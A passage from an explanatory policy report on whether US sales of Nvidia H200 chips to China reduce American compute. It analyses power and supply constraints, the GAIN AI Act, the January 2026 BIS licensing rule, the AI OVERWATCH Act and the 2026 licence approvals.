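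Phillips-Robins also expected that many H200s in a small sale would replace chips that Chinese developers were already smuggling in or renting abroad, so China's net gain would be smaller than the number of chips sold. This was a good point in December 2025, but it is weaker now that Washington has restricted remote access, because a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia needs H200s at home more than it did before.

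There is also a case for selling old chips that America can't use. A site already using all its power has to switch off about 10,700 working H200s for every 7,500 B200s it installs. If no other American site has power for the H200s, storing them benefits nobody. But they could go to companies in allied countries with spare electricity instead of to China. Those sales would bring in revenue and users for American technology without adding to China's compute. The 35,000 chips approved for the Gulf suggest that Washington could have allowed many more sales there before Chinese buyers were needed.

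Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, favours exporting American technology on a large scale, according to Laura Hiscott's *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Hiscott argues that the White House is wrong to expect buyers of American hardware to stay loyal to American software. She thinks it borrowed that idea from the competition over 5G mobile networks, and that AI works differently.

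### Huang's case for keeping Chinese developers

Huang's main argument for selling to China doesn't depend on who is short of power. He told Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that China contributes the most open models (ones that anybody can download and run). Those models now run best on Nvidia's chips. He expects that if Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will design their models for Huawei's chips, and companies in India, Africa and the Middle East will then adopt those models and buy hardware that suits the models. America would give up the Chinese market first and others afterwards, "all for the benefit of one company", by which he apparently meant an American AI lab.

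A shortage of power in America makes this case easier to accept. If an H200 comes from old stock that no American could use well, selling it takes nothing from American labs, and even a small chance of keeping Chinese developers might seem worthwhile. The remaining drawback is that China gains compute.

Patel answered that customers can switch. American labs already run their models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built successful rivals. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, citing x86 and Arm, the designs used in most computer and phone processors. He has a point about those two, which have kept their position for decades, but the biggest AI companies can afford to rewrite their software for another chip, as Anthropic and Google have shown.

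Beijing's policy is a bigger problem for Huang. Beijing reportedly wants companies to use Nvidia's chips for training and to prefer Chinese ones for running the finished models. Developers would then have to make their models work well on Huawei's chips whether or not Nvidia sells them H200s. The export controls also haven't driven them away from Nvidia so far. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington bans from export to China.

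Huang also argued that the controls achieve little because China has plenty of electricity. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he told Patel. He said China could connect four or ten times as many older chips without worrying about the power they use. The two-limit model supports this only if China has the older chips. Huang insisted that it does and that Huawei had shipped "millions". But McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

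We would also expect a country short of chips to have empty data centres with power connected. Every H200 sold to such a country adds its full computing power, whereas in a country limited by power some would sit idle. Patel said in the interview that because China has so much energy, the more chips it received, the more compute it would have. Huang's account of Chinese electricity is therefore a better argument against the sales than for them, unless, as he believes, China already has all the compute it needs for anything dangerous.

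### Can either side have it both ways?

Nvidia has claimed that demand exceeds supply and that its sales to China take nothing from Americans. Both claims can be true in three situations. The chips sold to China could come from stock that nobody else wants. They could come from factories that can't make anything American buyers are waiting for, as Howell argued for CSIS. Or the American buyers who are waiting could lack the power to run the chips they have ordered.

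The third of these would make the best use of Huang's statement that America is "limited by energy", but it fits poorly with Nvidia's decision in early 2026 to move H200 capacity to Rubin, which IFP says was made to meet American demand. Nvidia would have had less reason to do that if its American customers had had nowhere to put more chips.

In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, suggested that losing business to the new export rules would not hurt the company's revenue because it has a backlog of orders for newer chips such as Rubin, according to Technopolis News. Much of the lost business would be sales to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Many of these data centres buy the same generations of chip as American labs, so separate supply chains can't explain why the sales would be harmless.

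If the customers in the backlog can take those chips now, Chinese demand had been making them wait. If they can't take them yet, Nvidia's revenue should fall until they can. Kress's reassurance and the claim of no lost compute are both true only if customers will pay for chips and then store them, as Microsoft did in 2025. A customer loses something when its chips arrive later than they otherwise would have, though Nvidia could answer that it never promised Americans earlier delivery.

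The critics have a similar problem when they say both that America has a power crisis and that it is losing chips to China. McGuire writes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, and that China generates at least as much electricity as America. These claims are compatible, because a country can generate less electricity than its rival and still have enough sites connected to power for next month's chips. TechInsights' statement that Chinese demand competes directly with existing customers is a claim about chip supply, so it involves no contradiction either.

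Critics contradict themselves if they argue that American chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of power and also count 1.7 units of lost American compute for every unit China gains. That ratio assumes that spare power was available for every missing B200. If power is the limit, they should put the loss at zero for now, or at about 0.6 units per unit China gains where sites are waiting to replace H200s. Using the higher ratios for Rubin would require evidence that Chinese orders continued long enough for TSMC and the memory makers to shift capacity.

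Critics can avoid the problem by saying which companies are short of what, and when. For example, a lab could have lost Blackwells in 2026 that it had the power to run, and still run out of electricity in 2028. Critics could also drop the claim about lost American chips and rely on China's gain, which makes up most of the change in the American lead. Nvidia's assurances about American supply would then be irrelevant, and critics would have to show that the additional Chinese compute is dangerous enough to justify giving up the sales.

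## Can an export licence rule tell whether American buyers lose out?

To judge whether a Chinese order would leave American companies with less compute, a licensing official would need to know which scarce parts the order used, who else would have gotten them, and whether those buyers had the electricity to run more chips. Congress and BIS have both looked for simpler tests.

### The GAIN AI Act

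Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, co-sponsored the GAIN AI Act of 2025. Under the text published on 2 September (U.S. Congress, 2025), a company seeking a licence to export advanced chips to China would have had to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal, or the chance to buy the chips first. The seller would have offered them through a public notice lasting at least 15 business days, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests and did not expect the export to create one, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that sellers could not have offered foreign buyers a better price.

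Banks called it an "American first" measure and said companies should not export chips to China while Americans were waiting for them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed it. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, the group's Chris MacKenzie pointed out that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell-based chip for China that would be more powerful than the H100.

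Nvidia argued that its foreign sales did not deprive Americans of anything, so the bill would only restrict competition. The White House also opposed the bill. David Sacks, its AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and the administration worried that the bill would undermine its strategy of selling American chips worldwide. CSIS compared the right of first refusal to the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to control global access to AI chips, which the Trump administration had abandoned in May.

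The Senate passed the bill on 9 October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The House version did not include it (Brookings, *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*), and negotiators left it out of the final law. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia had lobbied for the bill's removal with White House support. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

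Unlike every later test, a right of first refusal doesn't depend on the seller's account of what Americans want. In early 2026, nobody outside Nvidia could tell whether American companies would have bought its unsold H200s at the Chinese price of about $27,000. A public offer at that price would have shown this within weeks and reached companies that had never placed an order.

It works much less well for new production. An American lab that wanted B200s would probably decline an offer of H200s, and Nvidia could then make those H200s with memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s. The backlog condition might have prevented this, but only if it covered every chip Americans were waiting for. Banks described it as applying to "those chips", meaning the ones the seller wanted to export.

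### The January 2026 rule

BIS adopted a similar idea by regulation a few weeks after Congress dropped the bill. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review of H200-class chips has to meet three conditions on supply:

1. The exporter must not fill the Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times".
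2. The order must not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
3. Exports of the chip to China and Macau must total no more than half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, its unit of computing performance, but for a single model this is the same as counting chips.

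IFP points out that the order-delay and foundry conditions protect American orders for gaming GPUs, server processors and smartphone chips as well as AI chips. On a literal reading, one late shipment of gaming GPUs could block a Chinese order. But both conditions cover only chips for use in the United States, so they mostly don't protect an American lab that loses chips for a data centre in Japan.

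The phrase "normal lead times" could greatly weaken the order-delay test. If customers normally wait a year for a Blackwell during a shortage, a year's wait doesn't count as a delay. The test also can't count orders that buyers never place because Nvidia has quoted them a long wait. BIS could partly fix this by comparing today's lead times with those from before the Chinese orders.

The cap is the easiest condition to calculate. IFP starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. If about 2.1 million were H200s and 75% of those went to American sites, the United States received roughly 1.58 million. Nvidia could then export half that number, about 787,500.

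None of those figures depends on how scarce chips are now. If TSMC and the memory makers had idle machines, the limit would still be 787,500, and it could block sales that would harm nobody. When the suppliers are at full capacity, the rule would still allow the sale of 787,500 new H200s, and making them could leave American buyers with up to 590,000 fewer B200s. The formula also gives a limit of zero for a chip that Nvidia sells only in China.

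*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the limit at 900,000 H200-equivalents and predicted that it would initially rise by 150,000 a quarter as Americans bought more. For that to happen, Americans would have to buy 300,000 chips a quarter, but worldwide sales of H100s and H200s outside China had already fallen to 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025. IFP's expectation that the limit would barely grow is more realistic.

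### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, relies less on measuring supply. He got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three export-control measures aimed at China that lawmakers added that month, and Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

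The bill's December version, as Faisal describes it, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the three measures to the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can remove a measure before the final vote, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

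A ban on Blackwell sales is much easier to apply than a supply test, since officials only have to identify the chip. It would stop China from buying the chips American labs want most, but Nvidia could still use the same memory and factory capacity to make H200s for China. Members of Congress could block the H200 licences, but they would need the same information as BIS to decide whether the sales hurt American buyers.

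### How one order could pass every test

In the earlier example, Chinese buyers order 20,000 new H200s. Nvidia has spare logic dies and packaging but no spare memory, so it makes 15,000 fewer B200s for American buyers to fill the order.

| Test | Could the order pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN, right of first refusal | Yes | American buyers decline the H200s because they want B200s |
| GAIN, no backlog | Perhaps | It passes if only a backlog of H200s counts |
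| BIS, no delayed orders | Yes | Nvidia quoted its American customers later dates from the start |
| BIS, no diverted foundry capacity | Yes, on a literal reading | The order takes only memory from the B200s |
| BIS, 50% cap | Yes | 20,000 is far below 787,500 |
| AI OVERWATCH | Yes, unless Congress objects | The H200 is not a Blackwell-class chip |

The foundry result does not cover memory, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron design the memory they make and so are not foundries. This may be surprising, since memory is the part that the H200 and B200 come closest to sharing. However, BIS's definition of an advanced chip includes some kinds of memory, and IFP wants the agency to question the memory makers too. Under IFP's broader reading of the rule, the order should fail.

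BIS should adopt the broader reading if it wants the rule to protect American supply. Otherwise Nvidia could meet both conditions and still take memory that would have gone into Google's TPUs. The order-delay test wouldn't help Google, since it covers only orders for the exporter's own chips.

Refusing a licence also comes too late to free capacity if Nvidia has already made the chips, as with the 250,000 H200s from early 2026. IFP argues that BIS should still check whether making them diverted capacity. That check could discourage Nvidia from stockpiling chips in the hope of a later licence, but only if Nvidia believed that BIS would refuse one.

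### Who could check the answers?

IAPS argues that BIS cannot verify exporters' certifications about order delays or foundry capacity. Exporters have a strong incentive to certify that there is no problem, and officials may face political pressure to approve sales. An American company whose order is late might complain, but it would have to show that the Chinese sale caused the delay. IAPS thinks diverted foundry capacity is even harder to detect, because BIS can't see foundries' order books and foundries have no incentive to report how they use their capacity.

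"No way" is a little too strong. The exporter has to supply supporting data, and BIS says in the rule that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. A company that gives the government false information also takes a legal risk. But the rule doesn't define "normal lead times", so it is hard to prove that a certification is false.

The rule requires independent laboratory tests of the chips but no outside check on supply. BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies make such estimates as a formality, but this one doesn't suggest that BIS expected a detailed study of the chip market with every application.

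IFP noted that BIS had given no method for deciding whether an export diverts chips, so it drew up questions for the agency to ask. For chips already in stock, the exporter would report:

- its inventory and outstanding orders
- how delivery times compare with those of the past two years
- the price it is offering China and the prices available to Americans
- any American inquiries in the past six months

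For new production, IFP proposes that BIS ask TSMC how fully it is using the relevant lines, whether other American customers would take the capacity if the Chinese order were cancelled, and whether continued H200 orders would delay the lines' conversion to 3-nanometre production. Memory makers would report how much of their customers' demand they could meet.

One of the most important questions is what Nvidia would have made instead of chips for China. Nvidia could answer this if it makes those chips with capacity it has already reserved. For example, its production plans from before and after it reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Rubins in March 2026 would have been better evidence than any outside estimate. If Nvidia books additional capacity for China, TSMC's answers matter more, because only TSMC knows who would otherwise have gotten that capacity.

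IFP also suggests that BIS consider treating an exporter's inability to provide information as a reason to refuse a licence. This would give Nvidia an incentive to get answers from its suppliers. But if applied strictly, it could block almost all new production for China, because an exporter can never be sure what a foundry would otherwise have done with the capacity.

Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, objects to the government steering Nvidia's production, and his objection is strongest here. To apply the foundry test properly, officials would have to study a company's production plans and decide which customers should have gotten the capacity. Howell also complains that the government already uses export controls to raise revenue and bargain over trade. If officials want a licence approved for one of those reasons, they are unlikely to look hard for evidence that the sale would harm American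 buyers. These problems also support simpler rules, such as a fixed quota or a ban, though Howell would presumably object to those even more.

### Should the rule ask about electricity?

None of the tests checks whether American buyers have the power to run the chips they would lose. The January rule requires exporters to provide only one power figure, the chip's peak consumption. IFP's questions come closest because they cover where American customers would install the chips, but a location doesn't show whether the site has electricity to run them.

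Suppose Nvidia can make 40,000 B200s in a quarter. American customers with finished sites want 35,000, and customers whose sites will open a year later want another 15,000. Nvidia supplies the finished sites first and has 5,000 left for the unfinished ones. If a Chinese order reduces Nvidia's B200 output by 10,000, the finished sites get 30,000 and the unfinished ones get none.

A test that counts only chips would put the American loss at 10,000. A test that also accounted for power would count 5,000 of those as compute lost now, and the other 5,000 as a loss only if Nvidia hadn't replaced them by the time the later sites opened. If the finished sites had needed only 25,000 chips, the Chinese order would not have reduced American compute that quarter.

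Adding the question would therefore help Nvidia's case when many American sites are late and hurt it when sites are ready. It would also make a public offer under a right of first refusal more informative, because some American companies might buy chips only to store them.

Electricity is easier to check than foundry capacity, since a site's owner should have a contract with a utility or an order for generators. BIS would have to ask whether a site will have power when the chips would arrive, because one without power today may have it by then. It would also have to count sites that are full but would replace old chips with new ones.

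Buyers and sellers would both have reasons to misstate when American sites will have power. American companies might promise power earlier than they could get it, so as to keep their place in the queue, while Nvidia would gain by saying those sites were behind schedule.

### How BIS used the rule in 2026

BIS approved licences covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records on 19 November, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

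BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies requested. The 50% cap alone could explain why it didn't approve more, because the approved total is close to estimates of the cap, which range from about 817,000 to one million for Nvidia and AMD together. The approvals therefore don't show that the supply tests held back the rest. The comparison with the cap is rough, because the approvals began before the January rule and may include weaker chips.

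The total also suggests that BIS was willing to license newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP estimated that AMD could export only about 30,000 chips under the cap. If nearly all the approved Nvidia chips were H200s, about 150,000 would have had to be newly made. At the time, TSMC and the memory makers said they could not meet demand. Unless BIS had evidence that those chips would be made with spare capacity, they seem unlikely to meet the foundry condition.

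BIS may have granted the licences before deciding whether American buyers would lose out. Under the rule, a company can get case-by-case review by promising to submit its certification before export. US records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That label is probably out of date for some of them, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October.

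Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, told the same House committee on 14 July that "very few shipments" had taken place under the licences and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). He also said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

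Kessler's figures show that China had received little compute by July, but American buyers could still have lost more than that, because Nvidia had used memory and factory capacity for the 250,000 new H200s months earlier. News reports of the hearing don't explain how BIS had checked the supply certifications.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gives some reason to doubt that the checks were thorough. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Fast approval doesn't prove that officials skipped the supply questions, but IAPS had warned about this kind of pressure.

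The January rule was still in force in early December 2026. Nvidia stopped its shipments to China in November despite having American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), but that didn't change the rule. Neither did BIS's rule on remote access, which took effect two days after Nvidia announced the halt, judging by Morrison Foerster's list of what the agency altered. BIS can still license H200s case by case, and if Nvidia resumes sales to China, it will have to make the same promises about American supply.
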